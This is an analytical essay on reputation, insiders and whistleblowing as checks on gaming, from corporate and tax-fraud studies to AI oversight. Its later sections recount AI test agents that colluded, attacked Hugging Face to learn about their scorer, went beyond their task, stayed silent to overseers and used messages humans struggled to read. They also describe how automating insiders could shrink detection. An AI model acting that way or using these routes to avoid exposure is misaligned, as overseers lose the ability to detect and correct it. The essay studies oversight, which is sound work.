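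If the company keeps each dollar of inflated value unless the fraud is exposed, legal penalties alone would deter the fraud only when the chance of exposure is at least 74 percent. Adding the reputational loss lowers that threshold to about 25 percent, but a company skilled enough to reduce its chance of exposure to 10 percent would still expect to profit.

Reputation also seems to depend on the other checks to reveal the gaming. Every company in the American sample had become a target of federal enforcement. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) reports that in Britain the news came in a single announcement from the regulator or the stock exchange. If investigators could no longer understand what a company had done, investors might never hear about it. Customers sometimes discover a bad product for themselves, but few can check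 a company's accounts.

### Partners and strangers

The British data are useful because the authorities published nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Private shareholder lawsuits were also very rare. Armour and colleagues studied announcements from 2001 to early 2011 and found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

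These losses occurred only when the company had wronged its own customers or investors. When it had harmed people who didn't trade with it, as in money laundering, the announcement had no effect on its share price.

Pollution follows the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated this result and also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data.

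The repeated-dealing condition explains the difference. An investor who learns that a company falsified its accounts has reason to doubt its next accounts and will pay less for its shares. A customer who learns that a factory poisoned a distant river may leave in disgust, but doesn't need to leave for self-protection, because the news gives no new reason to doubt the quality of the factory's goods. The people living by the river would willingly stop dealing with the factory, but they have no business to withdraw because they never bought anything from it.

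Tax avoidance resembles metric gaming more closely than accounting fraud does, and most of the people it harms do no business with the company. Hanlon and Slemrod (2007), in *What Does Tax Aggressiveness Signal?*, found that share prices fell on news that a company had used a tax shelter, but less than after other corporate misconduct. Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014), in *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance*, followed 118 companies publicly scrutinized over tax shelters. They looked for lost sales, higher advertising costs, worse press and departures of chief executives, finance directors and auditors, and found little sign of any. The companies' share prices recovered within a few weeks, and the companies went on avoiding as much tax as before.

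Investors have little reason to punish a company for saving them money on taxes. The tax authority does have a reason, but it can't stop dealing with the company. The most it can do is audit the company more closely.

The difference might instead arise because accounting fraud is a lie, while a tax shelter may be lawful. The other studies are evidence against this explanation. Polluters who broke the law suffered no significant reputational penalty, and all the companies in the British study had broken financial rules, regardless of whom they harmed.

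A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders, because reputation does so little to deter it. It notes that regulators had begun to do so with the banks that manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

### Fear of a penalty that may not come

Companies nevertheless behave as though tax avoidance could hurt their reputations. *An Examination of Reputational Costs and Tax Avoidance* (2017) found that companies with valuable consumer brands avoid less tax. The European Union now requires large multinationals to publish key financial data country by country, starting in 2026. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) found that companies under more media scrutiny raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 percentage points before the disclosures.

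Hanlon, Hoopes and Shackelford (2025), in *Corporate Tax Shaming*, reviewed the research on whether consumers, employees, politicians, suppliers or investors punish companies for avoiding tax. They concluded that companies often see a risk and change their behaviour, but that there isn't strong evidence that any of these groups reacts meaningfully.

Perhaps the companies with most to lose already avoid public scandals, and the ones caught using shelters are those whose customers don't care. The penalty would then be real for a famous brand even though it hardly shows up among the 118 companies. Or companies may overestimate how much the public minds. That fear deters them even if it is mistaken, but it would not deter a gamer that was better at predicting how people react.

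### Would a very strong AI need to keep our trust?

Economists call a contract self-enforcing when it holds without courts because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. In their reply to Hanson, Carlier and Davidson thought such contracts were unlikely to restrain an advanced AI once ordinary enforcement had failed. They argued that an AI the police and the military couldn't constrain would have little to gain from continued cooperation with people, because it could make a copy of itself to do the work, coerce people into doing it, or cooperate with other advanced AIs.

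In the terms used above, each of these is a better alternative, so the margin shrinks towards zero and reputation deters almost nothing.

One reply is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs, while a person can write one report or make one repair. Each repair takes the AI as long as 10 reports. If it instead writes 5 reports for a person in exchange for a repair, it saves half of that time, and the person gets five times as many reports as they could have written in the same hour. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it doesn't depend on how large the difference in ability is.

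The argument shows that the margin can stay above zero, but reputation deters cheating only if the margin is large compared with the gain from cheating. In the example, the AI saves the three minutes it would take to write 5 reports. That saving is a reason to hire the person, but a weak reason not to steal their computers given the chance. Cheap copying would also reduce the saving, because another copy of the AI could make the repair for the cost of the hardware and electricity.

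An AI that can defy the police and the military has an advantage in force as well as in skill. An AI that was only much more skilled than people would still have to buy electricity and computing power from whoever owned them. If the owners could cut it off and no other supplier would serve it, it could have a great deal to lose. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, which would give them still more to lose.

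The owners would still have to find out that the AI had cheated. Other AI systems might be better at detecting the cheating, and an AI that traded with them would have a reason to keep their trust. But those systems might keep trading with it however it treated people. If its most valuable partners were other AIs, people would be in the same position as the residents by the river.

### Who bears an AI's reputation

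A developer may replace an AI model within a year, whereas a company keeps its name for decades. In the illustration above, a gamer with only two periods of business left would lose 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, instead of 9, and in its last period it has no future business to lose. Future business may give a model no incentive at all, since the revenue goes to its developer. If the model has goals that extend beyond its own replacement, such as having later models share its goals, a good reputation could still be useful to it.

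If one copy of a model cheats, customers have good reason to suspect every copy, whereas one employee's cheating is only weak evidence about other employees. Running many copies also makes exposure more likely. If each copy that games has an independent 1 percent chance of being caught, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 will be caught, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. An AI that cared about all its copies would therefore risk a great deal for a small gain by gaming.

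The protection is weaker if the copies' chances of being caught aren't independent. Copies are likely to use the same method, so if overseers can't detect it in one copy, they may not detect it in any. A copy that cared only about its own task would also ignore the damage to the others. And customers might not suspect the other copies if the developer could plausibly blame one user's unusual instructions.

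The developer still has a reputation to protect, because it has customers and investors to lose and will outlast the model. Kolt notes that Jacob and Shapira expect developers to train their systems with this in mind. But the developer bears the losses when the model cheats, much as shareholders do when managers cheat. In the cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, managers falsified the accounts, and the measured losses fell on shareholders. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, and a developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but only if they know that something is wrong.

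Nobody appears to have measured how much business a developer loses when its AI misbehaves. The method used to measure such losses after accounting fraud requires a share price, which a privately owned developer doesn't have. A listed technology company may earn so much from other products that the effect of one incident on its share price would be hard to see.

The evidence on companies suggests that a developer should lose the most business when its agent harms customers rather than outsiders. A coding agent that fakes its test results cheats the customer who is paying for it, who then has good reason to try another developer. An agent that finds its user a tax loophole, or breaks into someone else's computers to finish a job, harms outsiders, and some customers may even prefer it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the immediate victim was another company, although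 customers could reasonably worry that the same agents might attack them next.

A customer who wants to leave a developer needs a better alternative. If all the leading models sometimes cheat, switching achieves little, and a business that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch.

A developer also controls much of what outsiders learn about its systems, and the more a scandal would harm the developer, the more it gains by keeping an incident quiet. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had itself detected and reported misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. If customers punished developers for every such report, developers would have a reason to publish fewer or to look less hard for problems. Customers could discourage this by punishing developers more severely for concealed incidents than for reported ones, but they would have to learn about the concealed incidents from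 someone other than the developer.

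## Insiders who can report

People who helped a company hide something are often the best placed to reveal it. In wholesale, the insider is the warehouse clerk who sees the lorries come back full.

If the clerk sends the owner a copy of the delivery records and a note explaining them, the owner only has to read the note and check it. The clerk doesn't have to be clever either, because the clerk was there when the goods came back. A more ingenious scheme is no harder for an insider to report, as long as the insider knows what it is.

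Insiders can also help when the gaming involves no lie. A judge can't learn from a company's accounts why it bought a factory halfway through a tax scheme, but the finance director knows and may have kept emails about it.

### Why a large firm struggles to keep a secret

Rich countries have far less tax evasion than their audit rates and penalties would produce if taxpayers only weighed the tax saved against the risk of a penalty. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, attribute this to the number of people who would have to keep quiet about the evasion. The American random audits showed that people rarely leave out wages that their employer also reports.

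Employers could lie too, however. A firm and its staff could agree to report half of everyone's wages and share the tax they save. The model explains why this seldom works in a large firm:

1. The firm needs accurate records. A family business can trade in cash and write little down, but a large company needs proper books to plan production, pay its staff and borrow money.
2. A firm that cheats therefore keeps true books alongside the false ones, and many employees use the true ones.
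3. Any of these employees may reveal them. One may quarrel with the boss, a new recruit may object to the cheating, and someone may hand a tax inspector the wrong set of books by mistake. The government may also offer a reward.
4. The government then audits the firm, finds everything with the insider's help, and charges the evaders the tax plus a penalty.
5. The firm and its staff foresee this, so they report honestly if exposure is likely enough.

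In this model, the government detects evasion only when it gets a tip. Real tax offices can find some evasion on their own, but the assumption makes the model a good test of how much insiders can help an overseer that can't detect anything itself. If all the employees could commit to never talking, the firm would report no income and pay no tax.

Let ε be the chance that any one insider talks, and N the number of insiders. If they act independently, the chance that at least one talks is

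1 − (1 − ε)^N

If each insider had a 1 percent chance of talking in any year, the yearly chance of exposure would be about 5 percent with 5 insiders, 39 percent with 50, and 99 percent with 500. Five insiders who had to keep a secret for ten years would also face about a 39 percent chance of exposure.

Evading £1 of tax saves £1, but if someone talks, the evader has to pay back the £1 and a penalty of θ on top. For people indifferent to risk, evasion stops paying when

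(1 + θ) × (1 − (1 − ε)^N) ≥ 1

The next table gives the number of insiders at which this happens, treating the scheme as lasting a single year.

| Penalty on top of the tax | Each insider has a 1% chance of talking | Each insider has a 0.1% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 179 | 1,791 |
| 75% | 85 | 847 |
| 200% | 41 | 406 |

In the first column, even a 20 percent penalty deters a firm with a few hundred insiders. Making the penalty ten times as large cuts the number of insiders needed for deterrence by more than three quarters, whereas making people ten times less likely to talk multiplies that number by ten. An overseer who relies on insiders therefore gains more from making them more likely to talk than from raising fines in the same proportion.

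Kleven and colleagues support the model with random audits of Danish firms, which found much less evasion in firms with more employees. But audits may miss cash sales at small firms, which would make the true difference larger, or complicated schemes at large firms, which would make it smaller.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if insiders decide independently. Colleagues share a boss, a culture and often a lawyer, so whatever keeps one quiet may keep them all quiet. Suppose that in nine firms out of ten nobody ever talks, and that in the tenth each insider has a 10 percent chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 1 percent, but the chance that anyone talks at a randomly chosen firm is at most 10 percent, however many insiders it has.

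| Insiders | Exposure if they act independently | Exposure if nine firms in ten are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

The difference matters little with a handful of insiders but a great deal in large firms, where the model's predictions are most optimistic, because hiring another hundred people who will all stay silent doesn't make a report more likely.

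The insider also needs usable evidence. In the model, the records prove the case once an insider reveals them. An employee who only remembers a conversation gives the overseer a suspicion, which the overseer then needs the skill to investigate. Copied files are much better evidence, and they stay useful after the employee has left.

Finally, someone has to be willing to report despite the personal consequences. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that an informant may lose a job, spend months looking for another and fall out with coworkers. They describe a Japanese rule that avoids most of this. Laid-off workers can claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and their claims show the government which employers were cheating. These workers have already lost their jobs, so they have less to lose by reporting.

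### The banker who reported UBS

Offshore accounts are a good test of this check because the IRS's random auditors had rarely found them. In 2000 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to tell the IRS about American clients who held American securities. According to the Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, UBS staff then helped clients evade the agreement by moving their assets to accounts in the names of sham companies or other people. Swiss bankers travelled to the United States about 3,800 times in 2004 to discuss clients' accounts, and UBS staff used encrypted laptops to avoid detection.

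One of the bankers, Bradley Birkenfeld, said he learned in 2005 that the bank's advice was illegal. The New York Times' *I.R.S. Awards $104 Million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a Whistle-Blower* (2012) reports that he complained to the compliance office without result and decided to become a government informant. He went to the Justice Department in 2007. ProgramBusiness' *Whistleblower Gets 104 Million in Tax Evasion Case* recounts that a department official later told the court he doubted the government would have discovered the fraud without Birkenfeld.

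In February 2009, UBS agreed to pay $780 million and to name some of its clients. The IRS demanded details of 52,000 American customers, and the US and Swiss governments settled on 4,450. The American authorities did not need to get better at reading tax returns to obtain the money or the names.

Birkenfeld had withheld information about his biggest client, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008 and received a 40-month prison sentence. ABA Journal's *Ex-Banker Birkenfeld Gets $104M for UBS Case Cooperation* mentions observers who thought his punishment would discourage other informants. The IRS paid him $104 million in September 2012, a few weeks after his release. It called his information exceptional in "both its breadth and depth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012).

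The case also shows a limit of the model. UBS needed bankers, managers and support staff to serve thousands of clients, yet the scheme ran for years before Birkenfeld went to the authorities. If 50 people (an invented figure) had known about it for seven years, and each had a 1 percent chance of talking in any year, the chance of exposure would have been about 97 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance each, it would have been about 30 percent. UBS executives risked prosecution under Swiss banking secrecy rules if they handed over customer lists, so the law helped keep people quiet.

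### Clients who confessed first

Exposing the bank put pressure on clients whose names the government did not have. In March 2009, the IRS opened the first of several voluntary disclosure programmes. People who declared a hidden account paid back taxes and a reduced penalty, and escaped criminal prosecution. Under a policy the Justice Department stated that year, people whose names the IRS obtained from UBS through the Swiss agreement could not join. Neither government disclosed exactly how the 4,450 names had been chosen, so a worried client had good reason to confess before finding out whether they were on the list.

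In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019) measured the response to the crackdown in the reports Americans must file on foreign accounts. The number of US residents filing for the first time rose from about 40,000 a year to about 90,000 in 2009. They attribute the extra 50,000 people, with accounts worth about $100 billion, to the crackdown. Only about 15,000 of the first-time filers joined the disclosure programme. Most of the others who came forward just began reporting their accounts and hoped that nobody would ask about earlier years.

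These disclosures raised reported capital income by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, and tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. Birkenfeld was not the only cause, because the United States was also signing information agreements with tax havens and preparing a new reporting law. The $100 billion was only about a tenth of what American households held offshore. Johannesen and colleagues cite research finding that other evaders moved their money to less cooperative havens or added shell companies.

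The reporting law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, passed in 2010 and took effect in 2014. It induces foreign banks to report Americans' accounts every year, so the IRS no longer has to wait for a banker with a grievance to come forward. However, it relies on the banks to report truthfully. The model's reasoning applies to them as well, because a bank that wanted to falsify thousands of reports would need many employees to keep quiet.

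Outside reports cover only part of a tax return, though. An earlier version of the paper (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez 2009) shows that a taxpayer whose wages the government can see perfectly may offset them with invented self-employment losses. The government can prevent this by disallowing self-employment losses or auditing them more strictly, but auditing them again requires a competent auditor.

### Measuring the effect of a leak

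The UBS case can't show how much an insider achieves alone, because so many policies changed after it. An earlier leak from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein is more informative. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician, copied the bank's customer files in 2002 and sold them to German intelligence several years later for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on 14 February 2008, when police raided the home or office of Klaus Zumwinkel, the chief executive of Deutsche Post, and detained him on suspicion of tax evasion.

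*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) compared foreign deposits in tax havens with those in other international banking centres. The two had grown at similar rates until the end of 2007. In the first quarter of 2008, deposits in havens fell by more than 10 percent relative to deposits in the other centres. Interbank deposits showed no such relative drop, which is evidence against the financial crisis as the explanation. The main American cases against Swiss banks began only six months later.

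Investors also reacted. Johannesen and Stolper found that shares in Swiss banks that later turned out to have helped Americans evade tax, or in their parent companies, lost an average of 2.2 percent over the four days after the leak, relative to what movements in the wider market would have predicted. The loss was 6.1 percent for banks that US prosecutors later investigated, 1.2 percent for those that later came forward themselves, and about zero for Swiss banks with no known link to evasion. The leak had not come from any of these banks.

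The leak therefore seems to have frightened people whose own names were not on Kieber's disk. The deposit figures show that money left the havens or stopped arriving, but they don't show where it went or whether these people started paying tax.

Later leaks had much smaller effects. Johannesen and Stolper identified 12 later newsworthy leaks of customer data up to 2016, including the Panama Papers. In the quarters when these leaks occurred, haven deposits fell by only about 2.5 percent relative to other deposits. They suggest that evaders and bankers learned from the first leak that customer data could get out, and learned little new from later ones. Greater publicity probably doesn't explain the first leak's larger effect, because it did not attract noticeably more internet searches than the others.

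The LGT leak was also the first they knew of from a tax haven bank. An industry with thousands of employees had apparently kept its customer lists secret until 2008, and then the lists began to leak regularly. The chance that an insider talks evidently changes over time rather than staying fixed at 1 percent. It can be close to zero for a long time and rise quickly once someone shows that talking is possible and that governments will pay for it.

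### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries helped detect fraud, and that detection did not depend mainly on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

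Business Ethics (2010) gives the numbers. In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own governance brought the fraud to light, and in the other 152 somebody else did. Employees were the largest group among the others, at 17 percent. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 15 percent and analysts for 14 percent. Journalists and industry regulators each accounted for 13 percent, auditors for 11 percent and the SEC for 7 percent. (The published shares add up to about 100 percent, so they appear to refer to the 152 cases and not to all 216.)

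Short sellers, analysts and auditors make up 40 percent, and they usually have to work out from the outside what a company is doing. A more skilled fraudster would make their work harder, but not an employee's. Insiders may also have helped some journalists and regulators, in which case the employees' share understates how much the system relies on insiders.

In the cases with a named employee, 82 percent of these employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities because they talked. Many said they would not do it again. Money can offset some of this harm. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that financial rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. If that holds elsewhere, an overseer can pay for tips without having to sort through many false ones.

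These cases can't show how much fraud stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated this using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under unusual scrutiny. Suppose this scrutiny exposed existing fraud at 3 percent of those clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1 percent of similar companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny must have missed at least two frauds in three.

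They estimate that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with results ranging from 29 to 52 percent depending on the measure of fraud. They also estimate that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. The share that stays hidden could be larger than estimated, because the investigators who examined Andersen's clients presumably missed some fraud too.

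Large listed companies have thousands of employees. If every employee knew about a fraud and independently had a 1 percent chance of talking within a year, hardly any fraud would last that long. So either most employees don't know about the fraud or those who know usually keep quiet. A gamer can try to bring about both.

### Keeping the circle small

The simplest method is to tell fewer people, so that a company of 50,000 may have only five insiders. Kleven and colleagues consider a version of their model in which only the employees whose pay the firm misreports know about the cheating. The firm then cheats for a few of its highest-paid people, because each of them saves more tax for the same risk of exposure. They think corporate tax shelters work in a similar way, since a few key accountants understand the scheme and the savings per person are large.

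If five insiders each have a 1 percent chance of exposing a scheme, exposure is so unlikely that the penalty would have to be about 19 times the tax to deter it. Finding a scheme that five people can run takes skill. UBS could not have run its scheme with five people because it had to look after thousands of clients.

A gamer can also divide knowledge of a scheme among insiders. If the scheme runs through 40 subsidiaries, the clerk who registers one of them sees an ordinary form and has nothing to report. Kleven and colleagues assume that this doesn't work, because a complaint about one part of the accounts leads investigators to the rest. That requires someone to notice a reason to complain and investigators to be able to trace the rest from there, and a gamer who divides the work well makes both less likely.

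Dividing knowledge makes a scheme harder to run, because people who don't know what their work is for make mistakes and can't correct one another's. The designer therefore has to plan for everything in advance, and a very skilled planner can do more of this than an ordinary one. Computer systems are a weak point because they bring the divided knowledge back together. Kieber, a technician, could take the customer files although he had never advised a client.

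The number of insiders a tax evader can pay to stay silent depends more on the size of the reward for reporting than on the evader's skill. The IRS offers informants 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers when the evasion exceeds $2 million. In Kleven and colleagues' model, an insider keeps quiet only if their share of the evasion is at least as large as the share they would get as a reward. At 15 percent, six insiders need at least 90 percent of the gains between them, which is possible, but seven need 105 percent. At 30 percent, four insiders are too many. A more skilled evader can't get around this limit if insiders care only about money and trust the government to pay.

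Real insiders also care about their careers and friends, and rewards can be slow and uncertain. Birkenfeld waited five years for his reward and spent part of that time in prison. An insider with a well-paid job may therefore accept much less than the reward in exchange for keeping quiet.

The choice of people therefore matters. A gamer can pick professionals who have long careers to protect, are bound by strict duties of confidentiality, or have done too much themselves to report anyone else. A gamer who is better at judging character will pick fewer people who talk. In the illustration with a 75 percent penalty, reducing each insider's chance of talking from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lets the firm trust about ten times as many people before evasion stops being profitable. Organized crime gets the same result by threatening violence, which relies on force rather than skill.

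Lost output usually stops a gamer from reducing the number of insiders indefinitely. Kleven and colleagues include this in their model by letting a firm choose its size. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a firm that produces £100 per worker at its best size keeps £70 after tax. Suppose it could evade all its tax only by staying tiny. It would do better to grow and pay if a tiny firm produced £60 per worker, but to stay tiny and evade if a tiny firm produced £80.

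In their account, governments could raise much more tax in the twentieth century partly because technology favoured large firms, which made it expensive to rely on a few trusted people. Greater skill has the opposite effect when it lets a few people do what used to take hundreds. Human gamers are therefore limited partly by what they lose when they involve only a few people, and a more capable gamer loses less.

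Overseers can respond with better rewards. Kleven and colleagues describe a scheme that could in theory break up even a two-person conspiracy. The government would choose one informant at random from those who came forward, forgive that person's tax and fine, and pay them a small part of what the others had evaded. They doubt it would work as well in practice, because an informant may lose more by reporting the others than a small reward is worth.

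In the model, if only one person knows about a scheme and the government can't find the evidence without a tip, no reward can get that person to tell the truth. This check therefore depends on how many people a scheme needs, and a more skilled gamer may need fewer.

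## AI systems that need no human staff

Suppose the owner of the wholesale business replaces the manager with an AI agent that negotiates with customers, writes the contracts and keeps the ledger. The agent finds that secretly promising refunds improves the sales figures. It does this without the sales staff and bookkeeper who might have told the owner. The warehouse clerk can still see the returned goods arrive, until the business buys machines to unload the lorries.

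A gamer has to deceive auditors, but it can remove insiders who might expose it by automating their jobs. Firms routinely automate jobs to save wages, so this is unlikely to arouse suspicion. If 500 people know about a scheme and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, it is almost certain to come out within a year. If AI takes over the work of 480 of them, the chance falls to 18 percent. The AI doesn't have to be more capable than the people it replaces, as long as it can do their work and doesn't reveal the scheme. A wider capability gap weakens this check further because a more capable AI can replace more people, including the few experts a human gamer would need.

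### What people still supply

AI systems in 2026 still depend on people for many things, but these people don't necessarily learn what the AI is doing.

| What people supply | Who supplies it | What they are likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electricity | Chip makers, data centre staff, power companies | How much computing the AI uses, but not what for |
| Physical work | Drivers, builders, laboratory technicians | One part of the plan, which may or may not look odd |
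| Legal signatures | Directors, accountants, lawyers | What the document says, and the reason for it if they ask |
| Approval | Managers, the developer's staff | Mostly what the AI tells them |

An AI can depend on thousands of people without any of them knowing enough to expose what it does. An electrician at a data centre, for example, is indispensable to the AI but couldn't expose a tax scheme that runs there. Signatures and approvals seem a more promising check because a law can require them even when the AI could manage without them, though a director who signs forty contracts a day on an AI's advice may know little more about such a scheme than the electrician does.

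The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on people in limited ways. They ran on OpenAI's computers, in tests that OpenAI's researchers had started. They also used other people's accounts and rented computing without permission. A few asked for access to private datasets and got it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Whoever approved those requests helped the agents without becoming an insider.

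AI is also taking over work that used to teach a developer's staff what was happening there, and reading a summary of what an agent did teaches them less than doing the work themselves. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without this help.

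### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

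Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, gaining administrator-level access to some systems and downloading private code and data.

The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they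 had.

Most of the other 500 probably weren't active at the right time. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

Few agents objected, although many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that decided not to take part because the attack was malicious. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third, which probably took part in the attack itself, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for data because that would be manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

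No agent reported the attack to a person. METR searched all the records and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human about what other agents were doing. Some decided it wasn't their job. Others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only the other participants were likely to read them.

METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their write-up. The records cover only agents that found the message board, and a little under 10 percent of those agents' activity on it is missing. The search for reports also relied on AI, though a successful report to OpenAI's staff would presumably have come to light anyway.

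### Why copies may all stay silent

If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none did would have been about six in a million. With a 0.1 percent chance each, it would have been 30 percent. So either each agent's chance of alerting someone was much lower than 1 percent, or the agents' decisions were not independent. We can't tell which from a single incident, and both may be true.

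The agents' independence is doubtful because about 95 percent of them were copies of one model, which OpenAI built for internal research. Copies of a model have had exactly the same training, whereas people who work for the same company have different upbringings, friends and consciences. If there is a 1 percent chance that this training produced a model that reports wrongdoing, 500 copies give about a 1 percent chance of a report, while 500 independent agents, each with a 1 percent chance of reporting, would give about 99 percent.

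Real copies do not behave identically, because they have different tasks, see different evidence, and choose their words partly at random. This may be why one agent refused to join while hundreds of its copies went ahead. The chance of a report therefore lies between the two extremes.

The agents also influenced one another. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. The 700 agents that joined were therefore closer to a single test of one model, under unusual conditions and with many of OpenAI's normal safeguards turned off, than to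 700 separate tests of how an AI behaves when it sees an attack.

Human conspiracies often fail because the members want different things. In the July incident, by contrast, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others, after other agents had urged them to, sometimes with considerable pressure. METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing their own. Offering rewards to informants won't help an overseer much if the potential informants care more about the group than about their own results.

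Some teams of AI agents are less united. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a supervising AI can have the same trouble with its subordinates that an employer has with staff. Each subordinate works from its own material and may not pass on its reasoning, so it has information that the supervisor lacks. It may also acquire goals that conflict with the supervisor's. The paper treats this as a problem to solve, but it could help an outside overseer, because a subordinate that knows about the gaming and has different goals might report it. A gamer that uses copies of itself, all with the same goals, avoids both the trouble with subordinates and the risk that one of them will inform on it.

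Using a second model may not make the informants independent either. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of these reported it. On 19 July, agents running yet another of OpenAI's internal models came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Models from one developer have probably learned many of the same habits, and models from different developers may share some too.

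Copies of a model behave similarly, which can help the overseer. A gamer who needs human staff can choose only loyal people, but if a model reliably reports gaming, the gamer can't avoid this by choosing different copies. The developer determines how likely the model is to report by how it trains the model. This helps the overseer if the developer wants the gaming exposed, but if the developer is the gamer, it can train the model to keep quiet, which an employer can't do to its staff.

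### The people who saw the warning signs

OpenAI's own staff had seen parts of the agents' behaviour weeks before the attack. Nobody had sworn them to secrecy, and they had no share in the proceeds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's account gives the order of events:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
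- On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made that system crash. Staff then found that agents had taken control of it, and they rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

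The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice it. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK reports that language models sorted through the company's security data for suspicious signals, and that connecting these signals revealed the break-in.

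On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence that the intruder might have been its own agents.

The staff who saw the message board in May and June had insider access. But unlike the warehouse clerk, who needs no training to see that the goods have come back, at least some of them didn't realize how much the board mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response.

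More capable agents may widen this difference without trying to hide anything. The messages in July were long strings of abbreviations, which other agents often understood at once. METR's investigators found them hard to interpret without a lot of context, even with AI help. An engineer who glances at a few such messages during a night shift is unlikely to work out what hundreds of agents are planning.

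### Questioning, watching and keeping records

An AI that doesn't volunteer information may still reveal it under questioning. A developer that has kept the model and the record of its work can restart a copy from any point in the record and ask what was going on. The developer can then repeat the interview with a fresh copy that doesn't know the earlier answers, which is impossible with a human witness. If a copy admits the gaming 5 percent of the time, 100 attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one admission.

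Questioning a model repeatedly doesn't help if it never admits anything, and copies that think alike may invent the same false story. An occasional confession could also be false, so the overseer needs evidence to check it against. Questioning copies separately works best when they have to invent details, because their stories may conflict. The copies must also have no way to agree on a story beforehand. OpenAI had intended its agents to be isolated from one another.

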